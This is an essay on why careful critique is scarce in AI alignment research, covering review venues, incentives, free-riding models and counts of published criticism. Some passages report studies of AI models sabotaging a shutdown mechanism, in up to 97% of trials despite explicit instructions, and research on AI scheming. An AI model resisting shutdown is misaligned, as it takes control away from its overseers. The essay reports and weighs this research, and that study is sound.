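# Why careful critique is scarce in AI alignment research, and proposals to pay for it

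## Critique in alignment research and the places it appears

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. Researchers work at frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models), in universities, in government institutes and non-profits, or alone on a grant. Much of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, and from two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where researchers post and discuss ideas. Far more alignment research now appears at machine-learning conferences and inside industry labs, as the organisers of the ILIAD alignment conferences note in *Proceedings of ILIAD*.

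A critique is a reasoned assessment of a piece of research that looks for errors, weak steps and overstated claims. It may be a referee's report, a long comment under a post or a whole paper in reply. A review is a critique that an editor, organiser or funder asked for. Private feedback means comments that colleagues give the authors, usually on a draft, and that other readers never see. It leaves few traces. A post may thank several people for their comments, but outsiders can't tell from the thanks whether those people found a serious fault or whether the authors fixed it.

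Some researchers who write few public critiques write many private ones. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, explained in a LessWrong thread, *Review AI alignment posts*, that the work he is more optimistic about usually consists of papers, and that he sends their authors private feedback. He guessed that making it public would take perhaps ten times the work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. That is one person's offhand estimate, but it shows why the number of public critiques is a poor measure of how much criticism authors get.

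### What a critic checks

Critics do three fairly separate jobs. They can check the details by going through a proof line by line, running the code or redoing the statistics. They can test the argument by asking whether the premises hold and whether the conclusion follows, even if every detail is right. Or they can judge whether the work matters, meaning whether the result, if true, would help anyone align an AI system.

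*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) mostly questions the reasoning from evidence to claims in research on AI "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals of its own. The paper objects that many claims in this literature rely on anecdotes and that studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions, and it compares these faults with those of the ape-language experiments of the 1960s and 1970s. It does not argue that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models, and it grants that the field already has many examples of good practice.

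In the LessWrong thread, one participant proposed a review form with separate sections for importance and details, and remarked that forum discussions have plenty about importance and little about details. Shah agreed about the forums, but said that academic reviewers spend most of their effort on details. When they assess importance, he said, they usually confirm only that a paper is new and addresses a problem the field already recognises. He expected a formal review of forum posts to repeat old disagreements about which research is worth doing at all, whereas he usually finds the details to be the useful part of a review.

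Shah also doubted that such reviewers would catch much, since they would have to reason better than the authors. Another participant answered that reviewers need only make different mistakes from the authors, not fewer. Shah conceded the point but still expected them to catch little. The reply seems right as far as it goes, and it means that a critic from another school of thought may notice what the author's friends all miss. But the same critic may lack the technical knowledge to check the details. One example from the thread was a specialist in abstract theories of agency, who might have little to offer on the methods of a paper about neural network internals. One participant thought that detailed checks help most soon after publication, while two years' hindsight is better for judging importance.

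### Where the work appears, and who criticises it there

Authors in this field can choose among several channels, and the choice largely determines what sort of critique they get.

| Channel | Who asks for a critique | Who reads it | What its writer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | Usually nobody; readers comment if a post interests them | Anyone | Upvotes and a reputation on the site |
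| arXiv, a public server for preprints | Nobody | The authors, or everyone if the critic publishes a reply | Nothing, unless the reply becomes a paper of its own |
| Reports from labs and institutes | The organisation, from colleagues and chosen outsiders | The authors | A line in the acknowledgements |
| Machine-learning conferences | The programme chairs | Authors, fellow reviewers and chairs; at some conferences the public | Usually no pay and no public credit |
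| Workshops | The organisers | Authors and organisers | Usually nothing, though ILIAD has offered fees |
| Traditional journals | The editor | Authors and editor | Usually no pay and no public credit |

The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed venue for the field, give the fullest published comparison of these channels in *An alignment journal: features and policies*. They have a reason to emphasize the weaknesses of existing venues, since they are proposing another, but their description mostly agrees with what researchers outside the project say.

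The ILIAD organisers reckon that feedback on forums takes hours or days, compared with months at a journal, and that it comes from people interested in the subject, so no editor has to guess whom to ask. But according to the journal founders, a few pieces attract deep scrutiny, while anything short of the most popular work often gets no deep expert review. Universities regard forum comments as informal, so an academic who writes a good one gets no professional credit for it. LessWrong also holds a yearly review, in which the site's organisers invite users to nominate and assess older posts. This is the closest the forums come to requesting critique.

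Preprints and lab reports also appear quickly, and they have no standing comment section where readers would know to look for objections. The moderators of arXiv screen papers for topic and basic form but do not check whether the results are correct. An organisation that publishes its own report chooses who reads the draft and normally keeps their comments private.

Every submission to a machine-learning conference gets reviews, which is an advantage over the forums. However, the programme chairs often draw the reviewers from the people who have submitted papers, and everyone works to the same deadline. The journal founders call the resulting pool restricted, rushed and weakly motivated. Seb Farquhar, another alignment researcher, gave similar reasons why his colleagues avoid peer-reviewed venues: a four-month turnaround counts as good, few reviewers know alignment, and many reviews show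 little effort or make irrelevant complaints. He partly blamed the authors, many of whom have never learned to write the kind of paper that conferences accept. Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, the new journal's managing editors, also describe in *An alignment journal: coming soon* work that needs closer assessment than a blog post gets but has a poor chance at a conference because of its subject matter, for instance because it improves no score on a standard benchmark.

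Workshops accept work of that kind, though their reviewing can be improvised. For the nine-paper first issue of its proceedings, ILIAD randomly assigned each submitter two submissions to review. The organisers report that people therefore often reviewed work outside their expertise, and that the process took more than eight months.

Traditional journals have the most formal procedure, but their editors and referees seldom know the alignment literature. A referee may also spend days on a paper, while the public learns only that the journal accepted it. The journal founders consider this a waste of expert time, but they do not want to publish the whole exchange because they think authors and reviewers are less honest and more combative in front of an audience. Confidentiality protects lazy reviewers as well as junior ones who might face reprisals.

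Peer review's verdict alone is still useful to some readers. Officials and funders often cannot judge a technical paper themselves, and *Against EA community received wisdom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends peer review on this ground. It points out that peer review has spread to practically every academic discipline and that governments base decisions on it whenever they can. This is evidence that peer review is useful to outsiders, but weaker evidence that reviewers find errors, since an institution can also spread because it confers prestige.

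### Claims that no quick experiment can settle

Critique is only one way scientists find their mistakes, and in many fields they find more through the next experiment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, use this case to explain what alignment lacks. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and worry mainly about research done by AI agents, but they say the difficulty affects human researchers too.

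Alignment researchers want to know whether an advanced AI system would take harmful actions that its developers never intended. They cannot safely test this by putting the system where it could do serious harm, so they rely on indirect evidence such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models, and readings of a model's internal states. Somebody then has to judge how much this evidence reveals about what the system would do. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "fuzzy" task, one without clear criteria for success, on which reasonable experts may disagree, as opposed to a "crisp" task such as proving a theorem. If the judgement is too optimistic, a company may deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues add that studies with shared assumptions can each be sound and still add up to an overconfident conclusion, which a critic who reviews one paper at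 a time would miss.

This does not apply equally to the whole field. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some research, they only check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether the mathematics is correct. He thinks humanity has a good record at this, and that much alignment research is of this kind. The rest is conceptual research, which people can't evaluate mainly by experiment or formal proof, so they have to rely on "just thinking about it". He considers the record there much weaker, and gives philosophy and futurism as typical cases. On this view, conceptual work depends on critique the most, because it has almost no other check.

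The dispute over "coherence theorems" is an example. For about fifteen years, writers on AI safety have cited theorems as showing that an agent must maximise expected utility (roughly, choose whatever gives the best average result, weighted by probability) or be liable to follow a *dominated* strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. They inferred that advanced AI systems would be maximisers of this kind, and probably inclined to gather resources and resist shutdown. In *There are no coherence theorems*, a philosopher who posts as EJT checked the theorems and found none with that conclusion. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, is that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. It does not involve dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments do concern guaranteed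 losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes one of the four axioms, completeness, which requires that for any two options the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

That leaves informal arguments that an agent with incomplete preferences will trade itself into a loss. Suppose an agent cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album, even with a dollar added to the egg. It might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar short. EJT replies that the agent can avoid every such loss by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. One commenter objected that by this standard one could also announce that there are no impossibility theorems about voting, since those rest on assumptions too. EJT answered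 that the post used earlier authors' definition of "coherence theorem". The objection has some force against the title, but it does not restore the inference about AI, which still needs a reason to expect complete preferences. This critique required reading the sources but no experiments, and by EJT's account the error had stood for more than a decade.

Empirical work is easier to check, though an experiment may settle less than it seems to. Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut the machine down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, possibly because they had something like a drive to survive. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a Google DeepMind team built a similar environment and varied the instructions. Google's Gemini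 2.5 Pro went straight on to the shutdown in 7% of 1,000 runs. This rose to 84% when the model was told in advance to allow shutdown, and to 100% when the team specified that this instruction overrode all others, even if the prompt added that the model would be wiped and replaced. The team was testing its own company's model, but the same wording also produced full compliance in two OpenAI models. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, but did not rule out such a drive.

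A reader argued in the comments that a model might well work out that shutdown would obstruct its task, as it would almost any task, and still obey such an explicit instruction. The worrying reasoning would then be present but outweighed. One of the team replied that following instructions and protecting the particular task explained everything they had seen, so the case was no longer evidence of a general tendency to self-preservation. The original study later passed peer review at a journal. That version, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. It also finds that the wording of the instruction matters, but some of its models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. The two sets of figures are compatible because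 the prompts differed. When the DeepMind team tried clarified prompts from Palisade's own follow-up work, those also removed less of the resistance than the team's own prompts did. A re-run could establish the effect of the wording, but people still disagree about what the behaviour implies for more capable systems.

Researchers disagree about whether the field has too little critique, and those who think it does propose four causes. Careful criticism takes a lot of time, and hardly anyone pays for it. It brings little status, because jobs, grants and reputation go mainly to people who publish new results. Critics may offend the colleagues, employers or funders their work depends on. And many readers defer to well-known researchers, accepting their conclusions without checking the arguments.

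## How scarce careful critique is

A complaint that the field has too little critique assumes some right amount. In what follows, critique is undersupplied when a piece of it would be worth more to all its readers together than it would cost to produce, and nobody writes it. If a critique would be worth *v*₁ to its first reader, *v*₂ to the second and so on up to *v*ₙ, and would cost its writer *c*, then it ought to exist whenever

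*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ > *c*

For a skilled researcher, the main sacrifice in writing a critique may be the other work they could have done with the time. The critique's readers include the paper's authors, who may abandon a bad idea sooner, and people who rely on the result without ever writing about it. Suppose a thorough check of a paper takes thirty hours and would spare each of a hundred readers half an hour of checking. It saves them fifty hours, so it is worth doing even if the critic finds nothing wrong.

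Counting critiques can't show whether there is this kind of shortage, because some posts need critique more than others. A post that nobody relies on may need none, while a mistaken claim that hundreds of people build on may still need one after forty comments have missed the mistake. The coherence theorems were such a case, if EJT is right. Counts also omit private feedback and don't measure what another critique would cost, so the disagreement about a shortage has mostly relied on testimony and arguments about incentives.

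### Who sees a shortage

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in *Review AI alignment posts* that over several years many people had told him they wished alignment had more of a review process. He had hesitated to set up anything official, partly because the field is too young to have shared standards of quality. Instead, he asked those people to try reviewing alignment posts from 2021 as part of LessWrong's yearly review. Users had nominated 88 posts, and Habryka thought the ten ranked highest in an early vote all deserved a fairly deep review, since many people would keep reading them for years and might base new research on them. He also said that a review he had written earlier had suggested new directions for his own work.

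The testimony is a little weaker than it sounds. The people Habryka said he had talked to included Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Both replied that they were not optimistic about a review process. Shah could not recall ever having been optimistic about one, and the conversation was apparently more than two years old. It is also easy to want more review when somebody else would have to write it.

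In the same thread, Seb Farquhar doubted a claim he had heard, that alignment researchers already get good enough feedback from colleagues and the Alignment Forum. Careful feedback takes a lot of work, so he expected people to give too little of it. He also expected authors to ask for too little, because criticism from people who think differently is uncomfortable to receive and takes work to use. If he is right about authors, a shortage could be hard to notice, because they would seem content with the feedback they had and few requests would go unanswered. He feared that researchers would form cliques that feel good about their own work and ignore everyone else's concerns.

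People do plenty of laborious things when they gain enough from them, so effort alone does not explain why careful critique is scarce. *An alignment journal: coming soon*, by the founders of the Alignment Journal, calls peer review a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it, and says that individual reviewers have too little incentive to provide it.

Another participant in Habryka's thread described how newcomers miss out on critique. Readers look at most posts within a few days of publication or never, and nobody expects established researchers to review novices' work. Commenters often seize on a small point and argue about that instead of the post as a whole. A well-known author may still get a serious reply, but a newcomer with a confused idea may never learn what is wrong with it.

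Some direct evidence suggests that authors want more critique than they get. In February 2021, adamShimi asked Alignment Forum users which posts a group of three volunteers should review in depth (*Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, 2021). Five people answered, and each suggested at least one of their own posts. One listed five posts whose claims he was confident in and invited readers to try to refute them. Another had never received any feedback on a post that he still found interesting. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who also writes forecasts of AI progress, had published a rebuttal of an argument that many people cited with approval, and he wanted a third person to judge who was right. His request comes close to the definition of undersupply, because a single careful reading could have helped everyone who cited the argument.

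These replies are weak evidence against Farquhar's guess that authors ask for too little critique. The five were answering an invitation, and authors who would rather not hear criticism had no reason to respond. Some also seem to have wanted attention as much as scrutiny. One recommended his own post because it had received little notice, and he could not tell whether readers disagreed with it or found it too obvious to discuss.

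Celia Ford, a journalist looking at the field from outside, came to a similar view. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* (December 2025), she concluded that the field's ideas "are not getting the scrutiny they deserve". She described researchers and funders who live and work close together in a few cities, and who publish on preprint servers and LessWrong because even a fast conference takes about three months. She also cited a list by David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, of the reasons non-academic safety researchers give for avoiding academic venues. One reason, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me", is an example of the low demand that Farquhar predicted.

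Ford's most useful example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the individual parts of a neural network compute. Researchers in natural language processing, an older field that studies how computers handle text, complained that newcomers to interpretability ignored mainstream venues and so tended to reinvent existing methods. A reviewer from that field could probably have easily named the earlier work and saved the newcomers much effort. Most of Ford's other evidence concerns how closely people in the field are connected. Close ties make groupthink more likely, but close colleagues can also be severe critics of each other's drafts.

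Several readers objected in the comments on Transformer's site. One pointed out that most participants in MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers, publish at a main conference. Another called the criticism a few years out of date, since many organisations now recruit well outside the field's original circles, and doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. Conferences review papers by default, so most MATS participants get some critique of their work, though Farquhar and the journal's founders both rate conference reviews poorly.

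### Doubts that more review would help

Much criticism, like Shah's comments on papers, stays private. A participant in *Review AI alignment posts* mentioned that some posts had been reviewed in detail in a private document before they appeared. If writers corrected their mistakes at that stage, later public critics would have fewer to find. But a private review gives readers no more reason to trust a post if they never hear of it. Some internal review also isn't critique in the sense used here. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff scrutinized the company's papers before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look.

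Popular work also gets a lot of public debate. Ford herself credited LessWrong and the Alignment Forum with quick, detailed, good-faith discussion that traditional venues rarely offer. Shah guessed that he had spent about six months in total debating the field's basic disagreements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published long written discussions between its researchers and people who disagreed with them. According to one participant in the thread, these changed the minds of many readers but not of the people arguing. The same participant found it plausible that the disputes needed ten to a hundred times as much work. Shah thought the difficulty was finding ways of arguing that would make progress. If he was right, more debate of the same kind would help little.

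Shlegeris shared Shah's main objection, that reviewers would have to reason better than the authors. Shah had often complained that alignment posts were conceptually confused or stated points without arguing for them. When asked about the posts at the top of the vote, he said he would expect little from a randomly selected alignment researcher's review of any of them.

One participant called this position self-defeating, because Shah and Shlegeris presumably believed they could see faults the authors had missed, which meant that competent reviewers existed but were busy. Shah partly agreed. He added that he had written several technical reviews as forum comments in the previous six months or so, and guessed that these had been worth little to anyone except the people who wrote the posts. If that guess is right, the value of such reviews, which is the left-hand side of the inequality, is small,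 and alignment has no shortage of them however few people write them. Shah said he would like to see somebody measure their value.

Shah said that when a good reviewer has gone through the details of a paper, it is much easier for him to see whether the evidence is stronger or weaker than it first appears. A second person's explanation can also help him understand the work. He did not claim that these benefits justified the reviewer's time, and said he had not thought much about it. His doubts were therefore mainly about the people likely to do the reviewing.

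The other reply to Shah is that a reviewer need only make different mistakes from the author. Suppose an author overlooks 20% of the errors in a draft, and a weaker reasoner reviewing it would overlook 60%. If they overlook errors independently, only 12% get past both of them (0.2 × 0.6), so the reviewer catches two-fifths of what the author missed. But a reviewer who shares the author's training and assumptions will tend to miss the same errors, and most of the original 20% may survive. False alarms also take time to refute. The participant who gave this reply granted that reviewers below a certain quality produce too much noise to be worth having.

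Shah's low expectations rested partly on his impression that people who comment on the forums know too little machine learning to judge a technical paper. That impression was of volunteers on two websites, and it might not hold for reviewers whom an editor picked for their expertise. Shah said his enthusiasm would depend on who the reviewers were, how much time they spent and how they were rewarded.

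### Counts of published critique

The most thorough count comes from other sciences. In *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022) examined the 15 journals with the highest impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles) in each of 22 disciplines, 330 journals in all. Only 207 of them (63%) accepted letters, commentaries or web comments criticising research they had already published. From each of these 207, the team randomly drew ten research articles published in 2018, except for one journal that had published only six that year. Of the resulting 2,066 articles, 39 (1.9%, 95% confidence interval 1.4% to 2.6%) had a web page that mentioned at least one critique.

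A journal may publish a critique without linking it to its target, so the team also made a second estimate, which they had not planned. Among the first ten eligible items they drew from each journal, 115 of 2,066 (5.6%) were themselves critiques. This method does not depend on links and can pick up critiques of much older papers, but it misses any that the bibliographic database did not index. Both estimates leave out the 123 journals that accepted no critiques. If the team had sampled those in the same way and found no critiques, the first figure would have been about 1.2%.

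The rates differ widely between fields. In clinical medicine 13% of the articles had a linked critique, and 31% of the items in the second estimate were critiques. Fifteen of the 22 disciplines had none by the first measure and seven had none by the second. In mathematics only two of the fifteen journals accepted critiques. Medical journals set the tightest limits on critiques, typically 400 words and four weeks after publication, so strict limits can't be the main reason other fields publish less criticism. Hardwicke and colleagues did not test the causes, but they suggested that fields may differ in their attitudes to criticism and in how much they need it. Because some fields may need less criticism, even an accurate low count does not prove a shortage.

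The 39 articles had attracted 58 critiques, typically about 250 words long. Most questioned the interpretation of the results, and 51 contained no new data or analysis. Authors replied to 44 of the critiques, and in 41 of those replies they maintained that their core claims were unchanged. Only two critiques led to a published correction. The team did not judge whether the authors were right to maintain their claims. The critiques had little visible effect on the authors. They may have changed how other readers used the articles, but the study did not measure that.

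These percentages are not comparable with rates of criticism on the alignment forums. The team excluded criticism on social media, on separate commenting sites and in later research papers, and most public criticism of alignment work takes one of those forms. If the same definition were applied to LessWrong, with comments there treated like a journal's web comments, the site would probably score far above 1.9%, because a short critical remark under a post would count. That score would only show that people discuss each other's posts.

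There is no known count of the share of alignment posts or papers that receive a substantive public critique. The closest evidence is a pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), in which one researcher examined ten papers: four on training models with human ratings of their answers, three on safety testing, two on mechanistic interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim.

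The result is consistent with a shortage of careful critique but is weak evidence for one. The sample was only ten papers, and nobody repeated the coding to check it. A more basic problem is that a paper can't cite a replication or critique published after it, so most new papers would fail the same test even in a heavily scrutinised field. A larger study, whose plan is already on a public register, could address the small sample. But to find out whether anyone has checked a paper's claims, a researcher would have to search the later papers and comments that discuss it.

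Figures on formal review are easier to find. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models, and 36% of them have appeared only as preprints, without peer review. One of these preprints, AdvBench, has more than 2,600 citations. Some of the citing papers may well criticise it, so it has not necessarily escaped scrutiny. But a fault in a test that so many researchers use would do a lot of harm, and finding it would be worth many hours of a reviewer's time. A direct measurement of undersupply would start by paying qualified people to check a random sample of heavily used papers and posts, recording their hours, and asking readers whether the findings changed what they did.

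## What a critique costs its writer and who benefits

Even when a critique would help its readers enough to justify the effort of writing it, the person who would have to write it usually weighs that effort against only their own, much smaller benefit. Suppose a critique of a widely read paper takes 20 hours to write and saves each of 200 readers half an hour. Together the readers save 100 hours, five times as long as the critique took to write. But a reader who wrote it would spend 20 hours to save half an hour, so if all 200 think only of their own time, nobody will write it.

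The readers could all gain by sharing the work. Twenty hours divided among 200 people is six minutes each, in return for thirty. But a published critique is a public good, so each reader does best if the other 199 contribute and they don't. Economists call this free riding, though it needn't involve any calculation, since most readers probably never notice that a critique is missing.

Private feedback avoids much of this problem because it goes to one person, who knows who gave it and can return the favour on the critic's next draft. A critic can't make the same arrangement with 200 strangers, which may be one reason why people who publish few critiques still comment on many drafts.

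When a critique has more potential readers, its absence is a greater loss, but nobody has more reason to write it. With 400 readers, the same 20 hours of work would save 200 hours in total, but still only half an hour per reader. The economist Mancur Olson went further in 1965, claiming that larger groups fall further short of the best supply of a collective good. *Let George Do It*, a paper on this problem, contrasts his claim with an obvious advantage of large groups, which is that one person's action can be enough for everyone.

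### Waiting for someone else

Some readers have far more than half an hour at stake. Suppose ten researchers each plan to build on the same result, which may be wrong. Checking it takes 20 hours and would save each of them an average of 40 hours of wasted work. Any one of them would gain by doing the check alone, but would gain more if somebody else did it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann gave the standard model of this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985).

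In the model, *N* people decide simultaneously whether to act. If at least one acts, everybody receives a benefit *b*. Each person who acts bears a cost *c*, which is less than *b*. Someone who acts is therefore sure of *b* − *c*, while someone who abstains gets *b* if anyone else acts and nothing otherwise.

The best outcome is for exactly one person to act, but the players have no way to agree who. Game theorists therefore look for a symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone abstains with the same probability *q* and nobody could do better by changing. The chance that all the others abstain is *q*^(*N* − 1). People will only leave their choice to chance if acting and abstaining are equally good on average, so

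*b* − *c* = *b* × (1 − *q*^(*N* − 1))

It follows that *q*^(*N* − 1) = *c*/*b*, and each person abstains with probability

*q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N* − 1))

Nobody acts if all *N* abstain, which has probability *q*^*N*, or

(*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1))

For the researchers, *c*/*b* is 20/40, or 0.5. The table gives the result for groups of several sizes.

| People | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
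|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |
| 100 | 0.7% | just under 50% |

Each person is less likely to volunteer in a larger group, as one would expect. More surprisingly, the last column shows that a group of a hundred is also more likely than a pair to produce no volunteer at all. In equilibrium, the chance that everybody *else* abstains equals *c*/*b*, here one half, whatever the size of the group. If it were higher, each person would prefer to act, and if it were lower, each would prefer to wait. The group fails only if the one remaining person abstains too, which becomes almost certain as the group grows, so the chance of failure rises towards one half.

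With ten researchers, there is also a 17% chance that two or more do the same check. On average, each researcher gains 20 hours, the same as if they had ignored the others and done the check themselves. The group therefore gains 200 hours in total, compared with 380 if they had agreed on one checker.

People in laboratories do better than the theory predicts. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, had groups of 2 to 12 people play the game repeatedly. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer, where the theory predicts they would be less likely to. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 people each play once in a group of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. If anyone volunteered, everyone in the group received 10 euros, and each volunteer paid 5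 euros, or 8 in some groups. When volunteering cost 5 euros, 31% of people in groups of three volunteered, almost exactly the predicted share, and a third of those groups got nothing. In the group of about 100 at that cost, 21% volunteered, where the theory predicts less than 1%. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, though Kopányi-Peuker ran only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) summarizes the experimental literature similarly: each person contributes less often in larger groups, but those groups do not usually fail more often.

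If alignment researchers behaved like these players, a popular paper would seldom lack a critic. But the players volunteered by making one choice on a screen, they knew the exact payoffs, and volunteering always cost them less than they gained from it. For each of the 200 readers who would save half an hour, writing the critique would take forty times as long as it saves them. Diekmann's model does not cover that case. A reader who considers only their own time faces no dilemma, because not writing the critique is always better for them.

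Timing matters too. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (2017) in which groups of three had two minutes for any one member to volunteer. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but in roughly two-thirds of those, the volunteer came forward in the last moments. A paper has no such deadline, so if each reader waits to see whether somebody else will object, most will have moved on before it becomes clear that nobody has.

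The model also assumes that one volunteer is enough, which is doubtful for critiques because different critics notice different things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals, and found that pairs of human reviewers overlapped by only 3.1%. A second reviewer may therefore waste much less effort than the model implies, and a paper that already has one critique may still need another.

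The model also leaves out that some critics enjoy finding mistakes, some want to be known for good judgement, and some want a competing theory to fail. The critic does not have to share any of these benefits. Someone who would happily spend 15 of the 20 hours for pleasure gives up only the other five. However, these motives do not necessarily lead critics to the papers that most need them. People who write for fun choose claims that are fun to refute, and a rival has little reason to report that a result held up.

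### The critic's hours

Writing a critique takes time, starting with the reading. Surveys of academic referees estimate that one review takes between five and eight and a half hours, and most referees already know the subject. Outsiders to alignment have more to learn. titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who is sceptical of claims that AI will cause human extinction, says a good outside critique requires learning the jargon, following the current debates for many hours, and then spending dozens more on the critique itself.

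The people who could check an alignment paper fastest are often senior researchers, whose own projects suffer while they do it. In the LessWrong thread where Rohin Shah and others discussed reviewing, one participant argued at length for more of it but would not claim that in-depth reviews were worth Shah's time. Another wanted researchers from opposing schools to spend about six months working only on their basic disagreements, but conceded that slightly less valuable people might have to do it. Shah used to run a newsletter on new alignment research, and according to someone in the thread, he tried to revive it but the revival did not last long. That person thought a part-time employee could take it over, but another replied that summarising papers well and having interesting opinions about them takes very rare skills.

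A critic has more work to do once the author answers. In a trial at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, found that an author's rebuttal to a single review in the control group averaged 807 words and the reviewer's replies averaged 110. The reviewer must read the rebuttal and write the replies, and may have to return to the paper to see who is right. ICLR ends this exchange after about three weeks, but a forum thread has no closing date, and other readers may take a critic's silence for a concession.

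Writing for the public also adds hours. If Shah's guess of ten times the work is right, two hours of private notes to an author would become the 20-hour critique in the example. One reason he gave was the variety of readers. An author needs only to hear that the third step assumes the conclusion, but other readers also need to know what that step is and why it matters. Shah's public forum comments mostly avoid this work because he writes them for particular people whose views he already knows. His other reason was that he would apply a higher standard in public, which he thinks is right. A mistake in a public critique can mislead hundreds of readers and damage the author's reputation, rather than just waste a little of the author's time as it would in a private note.

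If the author takes the private advice, the first two hours may bring much of the benefit. The other 18 hours help people who have already read the flawed version or want to know whether anyone has checked the paper. If each of them saves half an hour, the extra work breaks even at 36 readers. Many alignment papers probably have that many serious readers, but the calculation is no more reliable than Shah's offhand guess, and he doubted that people other than the authors got much from his reviews.

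No one has added up the time that alignment researchers spend on critique. *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) uses public data to estimate the time spent on peer review for academic journals. It starts with the 4.7 million articles that a large database listed for 2020 and assumes that journals accept 55% of the papers they send to reviewers, which implies that they rejected another 3.8 million after review. Counting three reviews for each accepted paper and two for each rejected one gives 21.8 million reviews. At six hours each, these took about 131 million hours, or a year's full-time work for some 74,000 people at American working hours.

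To price this time, they averaged the salaries of a postdoctoral researcher and a full professor and divided by annual working hours, which gave $69.25 an hour in the United States, or about $415 per review. They assigned reviews to countries in proportion to the articles each country produces, and valued US reviewing at $1.5 billion, Chinese at $627 million and British at $391 million. At the US hourly rate, the 20-hour critique costs nearly $1,400.

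Aczel and colleagues consider their totals underestimates, because the database omits some journals and they chose cautious values where they were unsure. But several inputs are uncertain. The hours are what reviewers remember spending, the number of reviews per paper comes from a company's general knowledge of the industry, and the team suspects that its Chinese salary figures are wrong. The estimate also covers only the cost of the reviews, which may have been worth much more or much less. "Donation" is not quite the right word either, because although journals rarely pay reviewers, universities pay most of them a salary and generally expect them to review. An independent alignment researcher on a grant often has no employer who expects them to review.

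Nearly 22 million reviews a year are also hard to reconcile with the free-riding argument, since the reviewers gained little directly. One difference from Diekmann's game is that an editor asks a particular person. The invitation settles who should act, which the game's players cannot do, and the editor will know if that person refuses. Oliver Habryka's appeal for reviews of the 2021 alignment posts, by contrast, went to everyone who had wished for more reviewing and did not assign posts to particular people. But an invitation does not reduce the work, and in a 2016 survey that the founders of the Alignment Journal cite, 75% of editors chose finding willing reviewers as the hardest part of their job.

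Journals also duplicate some of this work. Aczel and colleagues point out that when one journal rejects a paper, the next usually has it reviewed from scratch. The second set of reviewers may catch something new, but they also have to rediscover the problems the first set found.

### Who writes criticism anyway

Because careful criticism takes so much effort, people who write it without pay tend to have unusual reasons for doing so. titotal argues that this distorts the debate about whether AI could cause human extinction. People who accept that claim have an obvious reason to work on the problem, persuade others and prepare answers to objections. titotal estimates that they had about half a billion dollars in funding and hundreds of full-time staff. People who find the claim unconvincing can go back to whatever they think matters more. titotal compares them with atheists, who rarely go door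 to door as missionaries do. Hearing only from missionaries reflects who is motivated to speak and is very little evidence about whether God exists.

The sceptics who do write usually have some additional motive. titotal lists moral outrage at the movement, political loyalty, money, dislike of particular people, amusement, and irritation at uncorrected mistakes. Most of these affect what gets written. An outraged critic sounds hostile, a partisan leaves out whatever helps the other side, and someone who only wants to make friends laugh has no need to be fair. Writing a careful critique takes far more motivation than posting an insult, so insults will be more common even if the sceptics are right. titotal concludes that readers cannot settle who is right by comparing the quality of the two sides' existing writing, and should also ask how strong the sceptical case would look if a hundred people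 worked on it full time.

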